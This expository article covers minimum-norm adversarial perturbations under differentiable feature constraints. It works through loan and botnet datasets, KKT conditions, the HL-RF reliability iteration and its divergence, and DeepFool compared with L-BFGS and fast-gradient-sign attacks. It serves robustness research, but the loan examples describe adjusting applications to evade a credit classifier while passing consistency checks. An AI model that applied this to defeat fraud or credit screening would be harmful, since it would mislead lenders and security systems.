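# Minimum-norm adversarial perturbations under general differentiable constraints

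## The smallest valid change that flips a classifier

An adversarial perturbation is a change, usually small, to the input of a machine-learning classifier that makes it give a wrong answer. Most research on such perturbations concerns images, where almost any slight change to the pixels leaves another acceptable image. But the numbers in loan applications and records of network traffic depend on one another, and a change that ignores this dependence produces an input that could never occur. Finding the smallest change that flips the decision and still leaves a possible input is a constrained optimisation problem.

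The size of the smallest valid change that flips a classifier measures how far an input lies from a different decision. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) defines a classifier's robustness at a point this way, but for images, without having to satisfy rules relating the features.

### Features that depend on one another

The input x is a list of numbers called features. The classifier maps x to a real number f(x), called the classifier score, and the sign of the score gives the predicted class. A loan model might assign a positive score to applicants who will probably default and a negative score to the rest. The true label y is either +1 or −1, so the classifier is right exactly when y·f(x) is positive. The inputs with f(x) = 0 form the decision boundary. A model that compares a probability with a threshold also fits this description, with the probability minus the threshold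 as its score.

The gradient ∇f(x) lists the slope of f along each feature. It points in the direction the score rises fastest, and at a point on the decision boundary it is perpendicular to the boundary. A perturbation δ is the vector an attacker adds to x. Its l2 norm, ‖δ‖ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …), is the straight-line distance between x and x+δ. Features such as dollars and months have no common unit, so researchers usually rescale every feature, often to the range from 0 to 1, before measuring distances. Which change is smallest depends on that scaling.

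Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, worked out the rules for a public dataset of loans from the American company Lending Club. After their processing each loan has 47 features. Ten rules link features to one another, seven of them nonlinear, and 94 further conditions keep single features within bounds. One of the nonlinear rules is the standard formula for the instalment I on an amount L, at a rate R per month over T months:

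I = L · R(1+R)^T / ((1+R)^T − 1)

The formula gives an instalment of 332.14 dollars for a loan of 10,000 dollars at 1 percent a month over 36 months. An attacker who lowers the amount to 9,000 dollars must also lower the instalment to 298.93 dollars, or change the rate or the term so that the formula still holds. Otherwise, a simple arithmetic check exposes the application.

The same researchers studied traffic records from a university campus, which the classifier must sort into ordinary traffic and traffic from a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Each record has 756 features, built from packet counts, byte counts and durations on different ports, and 360 rules relate them. For example, a packet holds at most 1,500 bytes, so a record with ten packets cannot list more than 15,000 bytes.

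Both rules can be written as feature constraints of the form g_j(x+δ) ≤ b_j, where g_j is a differentiable function of the features and b_j is a number. The packet rule becomes bytes − 1500·packets ≤ 0. The instalment formula is an equality, so it becomes two opposite inequalities. Some rules don't fit this form. For example, in a dataset of web addresses that Simonetto and colleagues also used, a positive count of "http" requires a positive count of slashes, and if-then conditions like this have no useful gradient.

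Attacks designed for images do badly on such data. Projected gradient descent, the standard such attack, repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the classifier's error and moves back within the permitted distance of x whenever a step goes too far. When Simonetto and colleagues ran it against neural networks for both tasks, it caused misclassification for 22.2 percent of the loans and all the botnet records, but none of the resulting inputs satisfied the constraints.

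### The problem in symbols

With these definitions the task is to

minimise ½‖δ‖² over all δ, subject to

g_j(x+δ) ≤ b_j for every j, and y·f(x+δ) < 0.

A perturbed input x+δ that meets all the conditions is a valid adversarial example. Minimizing half the squared norm gives the same δ as minimizing the norm, and it makes the gradient of the objective equal to δ. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2025) states the problem for any differentiable constraints, though special cases of it are much older. If the classifier already misclassifies x, the answer is δ = 0 (*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, 2021), so the interesting inputs are those that start out valid and correctly classified.

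Because the inequality is strict, there may be no smallest change. Take a single feature with f(x) = x, and start from x = 1 with y = +1. Every negative number is misclassified, but none is closest to 1, because there is always another negative number nearer to zero. A closest point is guaranteed if the set is non-empty and closed, meaning that it contains its own edge. Grasmair proves this in lecture notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, using the fact that the squared distance is continuous and grows without limit far away. The usual remedy is therefore to pick a small negative number c and require y·f(x+δ) ≤ c. Nishad and colleagues suggest a c of about −0.0001, and Simonetto and colleagues use a similar tiny offset for strict inequalities between features.

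The constant c is a margin in units of score, so the distance it corresponds to depends on the classifier. Where f is nearly linear and no constraint interferes, the margin adds about |c|/‖∇f‖ to the length of the perturbation. Multiplying f by 1,000 changes no decisions but makes the distance corresponding to c 1,000 times smaller. A careful comparison between two classifiers must account for this, although the effect is slight for sensible values of c.

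### A two-feature example

As an example with one rule, let x = (1, 1) with label y = +1, let the score be f = 4 − x₁ − x₂, and let the rule be x₁·x₂ ≤ 2. The score at x is 2 and the product is 1, so the input is valid and the classifier labels it correctly. The decision boundary is the line x₁ + x₂ = 4. For simplicity, we set c = 0 and count a point on the boundary as flipped.

Without the rule, the smallest perturbation has a closed form for an affine score f(x) = w·x + β, meaning a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give it as −f(x)·w/‖w‖², which moves x perpendicularly onto the boundary. Here w = (−1, −1), so δ = (1, 1) and the perturbed input is (2, 2), at distance √2, about 1.41. The product of its coordinates is 4, twice what the rule allows. Moving it to the nearest valid point, (√2, √2), raises the score to 1.17 and restores the original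 class.

The exact answer follows from a little algebra. Write s for the sum x₁ + x₂ and p for the product x₁x₂. The squared distance from (1, 1) is then

(x₁ − 1)² + (x₂ − 1)² = (s − 1)² + 1 − 2p.

Misclassification requires s ≥ 4 and the rule requires p ≤ 2, so the squared distance is at least 9 + 1 − 4 = 6. Equality holds only when s = 4 and p = 2, which gives two points, (2+√2, 2−√2) ≈ (3.41, 0.59) and its mirror image (0.59, 3.41). Both lie at distance √6, about 2.45. The rule makes the smallest perturbation √3 times as long and gives it a very different direction, with one feature rising steeply while the other falls.

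The same example extends to more than two classes. A multiclass model computes one output F_k for each class k and predicts the class whose output is largest. It errs on an input of true class t as soon as another output reaches F_t. For each rival class k, the difference F_t − F_k serves as a two-class score with label +1, so the attacker solves one problem per rival and keeps the shortest δ. When all outputs are affine and there are no rules, the formula above gives the distance to each rival's boundary, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues choose the nearest one.

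Feature constraints can change which rival class is nearest. Suppose the example has a third class whose boundary with the true class is the line x₁ = 3. Without the rule, that boundary is at distance 2, farther than the original rival at √2. With the rule, the closest valid point beyond it is (3, 2/3), at distance 2.03, while the original rival is now at √6. An attack that picked its target class before applying the rule would therefore target the wrong class in this example.

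### Smallest distance or success within a budget

The problem above is the minimum-norm form, which seeks the smallest valid change that flips the classifier's decision. Much of the literature instead solves the fixed-budget form, which sets a limit ε in advance and searches the valid inputs with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε for one that the classifier gets wrong, usually by maximising a loss that measures the error. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) derive both forms from a trade-off between making the misclassification confident and keeping the perturbation small.

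In the two-feature example, a budget of ε = 2 admits no valid adversarial example. Someone who forgot the rule would find (2, 2) well within the budget and wrongly record a failure of the classifier. With ε = 3, valid examples exist. The one with the lowest score, f = −0.46, is at distance 3, although a valid change of size √6 is enough to flip the classifier.

Researchers use different statistics for fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks. For a fixed budget, they report the attack success rate, which is the share of inputs for which the attack succeeds within ε, or robust accuracy, which is the share the classifier still gets right. Under feature constraints, an attack succeeds only if the resulting input is both misclassified and valid, and Nishad and colleagues define the success rate this way. For minimum-norm attacks, researchers usually report the mean or median distance. Cinà and colleagues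 object that neither kind of statistic allows attacks to be compared directly or shows how far an attack's results are from the best possible ones.

Once the smallest perturbation for every input is known, the robust accuracy at any ε is the fraction of inputs whose smallest perturbation is larger than ε, so the whole curve of robust accuracy against ε can be drawn without another attack. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, drew such curves for 30 defended image classifiers and found that some of them cross, which means that the more robust of two models at one ε can be the less robust at another. When they moved ε away from the value that a popular leaderboard uses, 17 of the 20 models for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, shifted by at least five places in the l2 ranking.

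Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) also argue, in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, that the fixed-budget problem can have infinitely many best solutions when the budget is well above an input's smallest distance, and that different solvers then return different ones. On 88 CIFAR-10 images, they estimated a median smallest distance of 7.29 in the l1 norm, which adds up absolute changes. The customary budget is 12, so it was larger than needed for at least half of those images. The minimum-norm problem can also have several solutions, as in the two-feature example, but they are all the same distance from the input.

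The fixed-budget form still has a practical advantage. Its constraint is a ball around x, and moving a point back into a ball is easy, whereas the minimum-norm form has the classifier itself as a constraint. Rules between features remove much of that advantage, because the valid part of the ball can have a complicated shape. The two forms are also closely related, since a perfect solver for the fixed-budget form could find the minimum distance by raising and lowering ε.

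No practical solver is perfect. Scionis and colleagues stress that the distance an attack finds is only an upper bound on the true minimum, since a better attack might find a shorter one. This holds when the result is valid. If the attack ignores a rule, the reported distance can be too small, as in the example where it is √2 and the true minimum is √6. A distance reported for constrained data is therefore of little use until someone has checked that the perturbed point satisfies the rules.

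### When the problem is easy, and what nonlinearity costs

If f is affine and every rule is linear, the valid misclassified inputs form a polyhedron, a region with flat faces, and the task is to find its closest point to x. Lecture notes from the University of Washington formulate this as a quadratic program, which has a quadratic objective and linear constraints. Because the objective here is convex, standard solvers can find the exact answer, or show that none exists, with an amount of computation comparable to that of linear programming. The answer is also unique, because the region is closed and convex (it contains the straight segment between any two of its points), and Grasmair proves that such a set has exactly one closest point. If the rule in the two-feature example were x₂ ≤ 1.5 instead of the product rule, the only answer would be (2.5, 1.5), at distance 1.58.

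The problem is convex whenever y·f and all the g_j are convex, even if they are not linear. Convex functions curve upwards like a bowl. The product x₁x₂ is not convex, and a neural network's score generally isn't either. A nonlinear equality is worse, because it is equivalent to two opposite inequalities, which can both be convex only if the function is affine. The instalment formula is such an equality, so it makes the loan problem non-convex even when the scoring model is linear. If the applicant cannot change the rate or the term, the instalment is a fixed multiple of the amount, so the constraint is linear and no longer makes the problem non-convex. The difficulty of a set of rules therefore depends partly on which features the attacker can change.

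Without convexity, an algorithm can stop at a local minimum, a point that no small valid move improves even though a better point exists elsewhere. This can happen in the example if the starting input is moved from (1, 1) to (1.2, 1). The corner at (3.41, 0.59) is then 2.25 away from the input, and the corner at (0.59, 3.41) is 2.49 away. Both are local minima, so an algorithm that reaches the second corner can stop there and miss the closer one.

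The set of valid adversarial examples can also consist of separate pieces. In the example, s ≥ 4 and p ≤ 2 imply (x₁ − x₂)² = s² − 4p ≥ 8, so the two features must differ by at least √8 ≈ 2.83. The first feature is larger in one piece and the second is larger in the other, and every path between the pieces passes through points that are invalid or correctly classified. Similarly, if a lender offers only 36-month and 60-month loans, the term T must satisfy (T − 36)(T − 60) = 0. The left side is differentiable in T, but only two isolated values of T are allowed.

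Sometimes no valid adversarial example exists. With the added bounds x₁ ≤ 3 and x₂ ≤ 3, the example above has none, because reaching a sum of 4 while keeping the product at 2 or less requires one feature to be at least 3.41. A solver can prove this when the problem is convex, but if an attack on a non-convex problem finds nothing, the input may be safe or the search may have been poor.

*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) describes the minimum-norm problem as non-convex and NP-hard for non-trivial classifiers, so no known method solves every instance in a time that grows only moderately with its size. Mixed-integer programming, which combines continuous and whole-number unknowns, finds the exact answer for some kinds of network, but it takes too much computation for large, normally trained networks. Practical methods instead use gradients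 to search locally.

### Recognising a smallest perturbation

A local search needs a test for whether it has reached a local minimum. Davenport and Romberg (2026) explain in *Optimality conditions for constrained optimization* that an unconstrained minimisation looks for a point where the gradient vanishes, whereas in a constrained problem the condition also includes the gradients of the constraints. This gives the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions.

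The reasoning is geometric. Moving along −δ, straight back towards x, shortens the perturbation fastest. At a minimum, the constraints must block that move and every other move that would shorten δ. Only an active constraint, one that holds with equality at the point, can block a small move, and to first order it blocks exactly the directions that lean towards its gradient. All the shortening moves are blocked if −δ is itself a sum of the active constraints' gradients with non-negative weights. In symbols,

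δ + Σ λ_j ∇g_j(x+δ) + μ y ∇f(x+δ) = 0.

The weights λ_j and μ are the Lagrange multipliers. The point must satisfy all the constraints, no multiplier may be negative, and each multiplier must be zero unless its constraint is active:

λ_j ≥ 0, μ ≥ 0, λ_j·(g_j(x+δ) − b_j) = 0, μ·(y·f(x+δ) − c) = 0.

The last two equations are the complementarity conditions. A point that satisfies all the conditions above is a KKT point. Every local minimum is a KKT point if the active constraints meet a regularity condition, and it is enough for their gradients to be linearly independent.

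At the solution (2+√2, 2−√2) of the example, the perturbation is δ = (1+√2, 1−√2). The gradient of the rule is (x₂, x₁) = (2−√2, 2+√2), and the gradient of the score is (−1, −1). The two components of the KKT equation read

1 + √2 + λ(2 − √2) − μ = 0,

1 − √2 + λ(2 + √2) − μ = 0.

Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves 2√2 − 2√2·λ = 0, so λ = 1 and then μ = 3. Both multipliers are positive, as they should be with both constraints active.

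A multiplier also measures how fast the minimum of ½‖δ‖² changes as its constraint shifts. Loosening the rule from x₁x₂ ≤ 2 to x₁x₂ ≤ 2.1 lowers the minimum by λ times 0.1, from 3 to 2.9. The multiplier μ does the same for the margin c. Setting c = −0.0001 raises the minimum by about 0.0003 and the distance by about 0.00012, which is small enough to justify setting c to zero in the example.

When no feature constraint is active, every λ_j is zero and the equation reduces to δ = −μ y ∇f(x+δ). The perturbation is then parallel to the gradient of the score, and so perpendicular to the decision boundary. Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, use this property to test image attacks. They rescale a perturbation until it ends on the boundary, then compute the cosine of the angle between it and the boundary's normal at that point. A smallest perturbation must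 have a cosine of 1, so a lower value proves that a shorter one exists.

The cosine test is invalid when a feature constraint is active. In the example, the cosine between the true δ and the normal direction (1, 1) is 1/√3, or 0.577, an angle of nearly 55 degrees. The point (2, 2), which violates the constraint, has a cosine of 1. Linear constraints have the same effect. Under the cap x₂ ≤ 1.5, the correct δ has a cosine of 0.894. Choosing between candidates by cosine would mean rejecting the right answer in both cases.

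The smallest valid perturbation does not always end on the decision boundary. Suppose that an applicant to the earlier lender, which offers terms of 36 and 60 months, can change only the term, and that the decision flips at 48 months. From 36 months, the nearest valid change that flips the decision is to 60, well past the boundary. The misclassification condition is then inactive and μ is zero, and only the rule on allowed terms prevents a smaller change. Image attacks routinely end by shrinking the perturbation back towards the boundary, which would make this one invalid.

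The full KKT equation still provides a usable test in these cases. The test finds the non-negative multipliers on the active constraints that bring the equation's left-hand side closest to zero. The length of the remaining vector measures how far the point is from satisfying the condition. For linear constraints the test is decisive, because the KKT conditions are both necessary and sufficient there, according to Queen's University's *Inequality Constraints and KKT Conditions*. With nonlinear constraints or a nonlinear score, the test can only rule candidates out. For the starting point (1.2, 1), the corner at (0.59, 3.41) satisfies every condition, with λ ≈ 1.07 and μ ≈ 3.04, but is about a tenth farther away than the true minimum.

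## The closest-point problem in structural engineering, from 1974

Structural engineers were solving the minimum-norm problem, without feature constraints, about forty years before *DeepFool*. They wanted to know how far loads and material strengths must stray from their expected values before a structure fails. The vector u collects these uncertain quantities, rescaled so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and no two are correlated. A limit-state function g(u) is positive where the structure holds and negative where it fails, and the points with g(u) = 0 form the failure surface. The reliability index β is the distance from the origin to the nearest point of that surface, which engineers call the design point:

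β = min ‖u‖ subject to g(u) = 0.

If we replace u with δ and g(u) with y·f(x+δ), this becomes the problem of finding the smallest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary. The original input x corresponds to the expected state of the structure.

Engineers use this distance to quickly estimate the probability of failure. If the rescaled quantities follow normal distributions, their joint density falls with distance from the origin, so the design point is the most likely point of failure. Das Neves Carneiro and Conceição António (2023) explain in *Limit-behavior of a hybrid evolutionary algorithm for the Hasofer-Lind reliability index problem* that replacing the surface with a plane at that point gives a failure probability of about Φ(−β), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An index of 3 corresponds to roughly 1 failure in 740.

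Earlier engineers had linearised g once, at the expected values, and used g(0)/‖∇g(0)‖ as the index. Ditlevsen and Madsen (2005) show in *Structural Reliability Methods* that replacing g by its cube divides this index by three, even though the failure surface does not move. Cubing a classifier's score likewise changes no decision but reduces the one-step estimate of the distance to the boundary, f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖, to a third of its value. Hasofer and Lind removed the problem in *Exact and Invariant Second-Moment Code Format* (1974) by defining the index as the distance to the failure surface, which depends only on where the surface lies.

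### The Hasofer-Lind-Rackwitz-Fiessler iteration

The standard method for finding the design point linearises g at the current point u, which replaces the failure surface by a plane. It then moves to the point of that plane closest to the origin:

u_new = [∇g(u)·u − g(u)] ∇g(u) / ‖∇g(u)‖².

Rackwitz and Fiessler extended the method in 1978 to quantities that are not normally distributed, and engineers now call it the HL-RF iteration. For a classifier, the label y cancels and the step becomes

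δ_new = [∇f(x+δ)·δ − f(x+δ)] ∇f(x+δ) / ‖∇f(x+δ)‖².

HL-RF projects the original input at every step, whereas DeepFool projects the current point. SuperDeepFool's projection step uses the same formula as HL-RF.

If the boundary is flat, one step gives the exact answer. On a curved boundary, the iteration can stop only where u_new = u. Taking the dot product of both sides with ∇g(u) then gives g(u) = 0, and the formula makes u parallel to ∇g(u). These are the KKT conditions for the problem without feature constraints. Ditlevsen and Madsen therefore conclude that a limit of the sequence is "possibly" a locally closest point and warn that the sequence may have no limit.

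*Slides on FOSM and FORM* (2024), from a University of British Columbia course, describes a method that checks both conditions before stopping. The value of g must be small compared with its starting value, and the part of u perpendicular to the gradient must be short. The second check is the cosine test from the previous section, expressed as a length.

Ditlevsen and Madsen also extend the step to points where several surfaces meet. They linearise every surface and choose the point closest to the origin among those on all the planes. In the two-feature example, the surfaces are x₁ + x₂ = 4 and x₁x₂ = 2. Repeating this step from (2, 1) gives (4, 0), (3.5, 0.5) and (3.417, 0.583), which approach the correct corner at (3.41, 0.59). But the method requires knowing in advance which constraints are active, and it cannot start from the original input (1, 1), where the two linearised constraints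 are parallel lines.

### Distance times curvature

Whether full steps converge near a solution depends on the product of two numbers. In two dimensions, choose axes so that the solution is (0, β), and describe the surface near it by

g(u) = β − u₂ + ½κu₁².

Here κ is the curvature of the surface, positive if it bends away from the origin. The gradient is (κu₁, −1), and the bracket in the HL-RF formula equals ½κu₁² − β. The new sideways coordinate is therefore

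−κu₁(β − ½κu₁²) / (1 + κ²u₁²) ≈ −βκ·u₁.

Each step multiplies a small sideways error by about −βκ. An error in u₂ has no effect here, because u₂ drops out of the formula. For a general smooth g in more dimensions, the same calculation gives one such factor for each principal curvature of the surface. Full steps converge from nearby starting points if every product βκ lies strictly between −1 and 1.

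A surface that bends towards the origin causes little trouble. Its κ is negative, and if βκ were below −1, the surface would curve inside the sphere of radius β and the point would not be a minimum. Ditlevsen and Madsen work through a parabola of this kind, and β settles at 0.1360 within three steps.

When the surface bends away from the origin, βκ can be 1 or greater. Full steps can then diverge even if the region beyond the surface is convex and so has a single closest point and no other local minimum. Convergence depends on distance as much as curvature, so full steps that converge on a boundary 0.1 away from the input can fail on an equally curved boundary 10 away.

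The iteration fails to converge on the parabola g(u) = 1 − u₂ + u₁² = 0. The parabola's closest point to the origin is (0, 1), with β = 1 and κ = 2, so each full step roughly doubles a small sideways error and reverses its sign. Starting from (0.1, 1), the sideways coordinate becomes −0.190, then 0.321, −0.408 and 0.408. From there the iteration alternates between (1/√6, 1/2) and (−1/√6, 1/2), because the formula maps each point exactly to the other.

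At both points g is 2/3, so neither reaches the boundary. Each is 0.645 from the origin, whereas the true minimum distance is 1. As an attack on a classifier, either point would be a perturbation about a third too short, and it would leave the decision unchanged.

The two points are equally far from the origin, so the computed β stops changing even though u keeps jumping between them. Keshtegar and Miri (2013), in *An Enhanced HL-RF Method for the Computation of Structural Failure Probability*, list a version of HL-RF that stops once β changes by no more than a millionth. That test would accept 0.645 as the answer, although both UBC checks would reject it.

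### From cycles to chaos

For the parabolas in this family, the behaviour worsens as βκ grows. A two-point cycle appears once βκ exceeds 1. Its points are mirror images up to βκ = 4 and lie at different distances beyond that. With β = 1 and κ = 5, for example, the computed distance alternates between 0.695 and 0.191. This cycle becomes unstable in turn when βκ reaches about 6.2.

Keshtegar and Miri found similar behaviour on a quadratic function of four random variables, fitted to a pipeline, where HL-RF alternated between 1.04958 and 1.15364. Their version, which shortens the steps, settled at 1.33053. In *A new directional stability transformation method of chaos control*, Meng, Li and colleagues (2017) treated the iteration as a dynamical system. They derived its Lyapunov exponents, which measure how quickly neighbouring sequences separate, and used them to identify bifurcations, periodic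 oscillation and chaos.

Roudak, Karamloo and Shayanfar (2022) ran HL-RF on nine difficult problems in *An Iterative Two-step Lagrangian-based Method for Evaluation of Structural Reliability Index*, and it converged on none. HL-RF behaved chaotically on a cubic with an added cosine term. They explain the oscillation geometrically, saying that the gradient at one point sends the iteration to a second point, where the gradient sends it back.

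Two benchmark problems in *New Optimization Algorithms for Structural Reliability Analysis* (Santos, Matioli and Beck, 2012) show how easily a test can miss the instability. Both use the function X₁³ + X₂³ − 18 with standard deviations of 5. When both means are 10, HL-RF finds β = 2.2401 in seven iterations. When one mean is 9.9, it has not converged after 100 iterations, and its last value is 1.1656 instead of 2.2260. The product βκ is about 7.6 in both cases. With equal means, there is no sideways error to multiply because the start lies exactly on the line of symmetry, but changing one mean by 0.1 introduces such an error.

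### Shorter steps and merit functions

The simplest fix is to go only part of the way to u_new. If s is the fraction of the step taken, the sideways factor changes from −βκ to 1 − s(1 + βκ), and the iteration converges locally when s is less than 2/(1 + βκ), where κ is the largest curvature. For the parabola with βκ = 2, the limit is 2/3. Half steps from (0.1, 1) give sideways coordinates of −0.045, 0.022 and −0.011, roughly halving the error each time. But a fixed half step still only halves the error on a flat boundary, where a full step would finish at once. The right fraction also depends on a curvature that the user doesn't know.

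Liu and Der Kiureghian (1986), in *Optimization Algorithms for Structural Reliability Analysis*, and again in an article of 1991, therefore chose the fraction anew at each step. They kept the HL-RF direction d = u_new − u and introduced a merit function, a single number that should fall whenever the search makes progress:

m(u) = ½‖u − (∇g·u/‖∇g‖²)∇g‖² + ½c·g(u)².

The first term measures how far u is from being parallel to the gradient, and the second measures how far u is from the surface. Both are zero at every KKT point, including points that are locally farthest from the origin. Santos and colleagues add that this function can have minima that do not solve the problem, and that moving along d does not always lower the function's value.

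In 1995 Zhang and Der Kiureghian, in *Two Improved Algorithms for Reliability Analysis*, replaced it with a simpler function that charges for length and for distance from the surface:

m(u) = ½‖u‖² + c·|g(u)|, with c > ‖u‖/‖∇g(u)‖.

They prove that a small move along d lowers this function unless u already satisfies the KKT conditions. Because ∇g·d = −g, the second term falls at the rate c|g|. The first term can rise at a rate of at most |g|·‖u‖/‖∇g‖, which is less than c|g| when c exceeds the stated threshold. At the solution, that threshold equals the Lagrange multiplier μ of the misclassification condition.

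The Armijo rule then sets the step length. It tries the full step first, then typically a half, a quarter and so on, and accepts the first that lowers the merit function by at least a set fraction of the decrease its slope predicts. On the parabola, the two points of the cycle have equal merit, so the rule rejects the full step between them. The half step leads to (0, 1/2), and with c = 2 the rule accepts the next full step, which lands on (0, 1).

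A worked example in Song's *Topics in Structural Reliability* (Seoul National University) uses a function with a sine term and sets c to 10. The first full step moves away from the failure surface and raises the merit from 78.7 to about 127. A half step instead lowers the merit to 74.6, so the algorithm accepts the half step.

Zhang and Der Kiureghian describe their algorithm as globally convergent if g is differentiable. "Global" here means that the search may start anywhere, not that it will find the globally closest point. They prove only the part about the direction of descent and cite a standard optimisation textbook for the rest. The argument also relies on conditions that differentiability does not guarantee. The gradient must stay bounded away from zero, because the formula for d divides by it and the threshold for c would otherwise grow without limit. The points visited must also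 stay in a bounded region.

Santos and colleagues tried to avoid the kink that |g| has on the surface by using the merit function ½‖u‖² + ½c·g(u)² instead. They state that their algorithm converges to a stationary point of this function that also solves the original problem, but no such point exists for a fixed c. Since g is zero on the surface, the gradient there is u, which is not zero at the design point. Their algorithm does change c at every step, but the convergence theorem they rely on assumes a single fixed merit function.

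### What the repairs achieved in tests

Zhang and Der Kiureghian compared their version with the 1991 one on two problems. The first was the four-variable function on which Keshtegar and Miri later found the cycle, and the second was an elastic plate with 20 random variables. Both versions reached the same β, but theirs needed fewer gradients, 7 instead of 15 on the first problem and 4 instead of 21 on the second. This saving matters in engineering because one evaluation of g can require a finite-element calculation of the whole structure.

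Santos and colleagues' larger comparison used 25 problems. Plain HL-RF solved 72 percent of them, Zhang and Der Kiureghian's version 88 percent, and Santos and colleagues' own version 92 percent. On the problem with means of 10 and 9.9, step control found the correct β in 32 iterations. All three versions failed on two water-pipe networks because they reached points where the gradient was zero. Step control can also require many evaluations of g. On a function with small, rapid sine ripples, Zhang and Der Kiureghian's version evaluated g 97,175 times in 100 iterations without meeting the stopping test, although its β was very close to the correct value.

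These success rates include at least one wrong answer. For the function 3 − ½(X₁ − X₂)² − (X₁ + X₂)/√2, all three HL-RF versions report β = 3. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns the failure surface into the parabola p = 3 − q², where p = (X₁ + X₂)/√2 and q = (X₁ − X₂)/√2. The squared distance from the origin is then q⁴ − 5q² + 9, whose minimum is 2.75, so the true β is √2.75, or about 1.66. The reported point is a KKT point, but it is locally the farthest point on the surface from the origin. The algorithms started at the origin, where the gradient points straight at the reported point, and stopped after one step. Starting slightly to one side would have exposed the error, because βκ is −6 at the reported point and full steps move away from it.

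Methods that converge do not always reach the same value. For the four-variable pipeline function, Keshtegar and Miri report 1.331, Zhang and Der Kiureghian 1.35, and Santos and colleagues 1.365.

The version without step control still appears in new code. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Programming Geotechnical Reliability Algorithms using Generative AI*, asked ChatGPT for a program to compute the reliability index, and it wrote the full-step HL-RF iteration. On two test cases the program gave 2.74 and 3.56, close to the 2.76 and 3.58 that the researchers got from ten million random samples. But the program prints its latest β even if it hasn't converged after 100 iterations. Given the parabola and a start slightly off the axis, it would print 0.645.

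## DeepFool and the penalty methods, 2013 to 2016

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, posed the closest-point problem for image classifiers. They looked for the smallest change that makes a neural network assign an image to a chosen wrong class while every pixel stays between 0 and 1. Because this is hard to solve directly, they moved the condition on the class into the objective:

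minimise α‖δ‖ + loss(x+δ) subject to 0 ≤ x_i + δ_i ≤ 1 for every pixel i.

The loss is low when the network gives the chosen class a high probability. For each weight α, the method ran L-BFGS, a solver that estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients. The version used also keeps the variables within upper and lower bounds. An outer search then adjusted α.

A minimiser of this sum is the shortest perturbation that reaches its level of loss, because a shorter one with the same loss would make the sum smaller. The search must therefore find the α at which the loss is just low enough to change the class. In the two-feature example without its rule, with loss log(1 + e^f), the minimiser for α = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 lies exactly on the boundary, at distance 1.41 from the original input. At α = 0.1 it lies 3.24 away, far past the boundary, and above α = 1.25 it is the original input itself.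 The right choice is the largest α that still changes the class. The paper specifies the smallest, which would be correct if the weight multiplied the loss instead of the norm.

Szegedy and colleagues state that the method is exact for convex losses and approximate for neural networks, whose losses are not convex. With three or more classes, it is generally inexact even for an affine classifier, because the gradient of the loss combines the directions towards all the rival classes, whereas the shortest perturbation usually points directly towards a single boundary.

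The approximation was good enough to show how close the boundaries are. One small network for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, had a test error of 1.64 percent, but perturbations with an average root-mean-square size of 0.058 per pixel, or an l2 norm of about 1.6, made it misclassify every training image. Random noise about five times as large caused errors on only 5 percent of them.

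*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) describes the L-BFGS attack as reliable but too slow to run inside a training loop. It also introduces the fast gradient sign method, which computes the gradient of the loss once and moves every pixel up or down by the same amount ε, according to the gradient's sign. This method is fast, but it does not search for the smallest change.

### DeepFool step by step

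DeepFool is nearly as simple as the fast gradient sign method but does try to keep the perturbation small. It repeatedly applies the closed form for an affine score to a score that is not affine. For two classes the algorithm is:

1. Start at x₀ = x.
2. Compute the score and its gradient at the current point x_i.
3. Add r_i = −f(x_i)∇f(x_i)/‖∇f(x_i)‖², the shortest step to the boundary of the linearised score.
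4. Repeat until the sign of f differs from its sign at x.
5. Multiply the sum of all the steps by 1.02.

The last step overshoots because the iteration often converges to the boundary without crossing it. If f is convex and positive at the start, its linearisation lies below it everywhere, so f is still zero or positive after every step. In exact arithmetic, the sign test would then never end the loop. An implementation needs to include the overshoot in the test or limit the number of steps.

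With several classes, DeepFool linearises the boundary with each rival class and steps to the nearest linearised boundary. It chooses again at every iteration, so the rival class can change. Each iteration needs one gradient per class considered.

The published DeepFool algorithm does not keep pixels between 0 and 1, whereas the L-BFGS attack does. This may explain part of any difference in length between their perturbations.

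### The 2015 comparison

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared the three attacks on six networks. They divided the l2 norm of each perturbation by the norm of the image and averaged the result over the test set. The times are for one image.

| Network and dataset | DeepFool | L-BFGS | Fast gradient sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 (110 ms) | 0.25 (over 4 s) | 1.0 (20 ms) |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 (50 ms) | 0.12 (over 2 s) | 0.39 (10 ms) |
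| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 (1,100 ms) | 0.024 (over 50 s) | 0.12 (180 ms) |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 (220 ms) | 0.039 (over 7 s) | 0.13 (50 ms) |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 (510 ms) | – | 0.035 (50 ms) |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 (800 ms) | – | 0.047 (80 ms) |

DeepFool found perturbations 4 to 23 percent shorter than those from L-BFGS and was more than 30 times faster, usually needing fewer than three iterations. On ImageNet, a perturbation with about a five-hundredth of the image's norm was enough to make GoogLeNet misclassify the image.

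The comparison with the fast gradient sign method is less fair. That method changes every pixel equally, which suits the l∞ norm (the largest change to any pixel) but makes the perturbation larger than necessary in l2. The comparison also used one ε for all images, the smallest that fooled the network on 90 percent of them, so most images received a larger change than they needed. When both attacks were measured in l∞, DeepFool's advantage on the four smaller networks shrank from a factor of about 3.5–5 to about 2–3.

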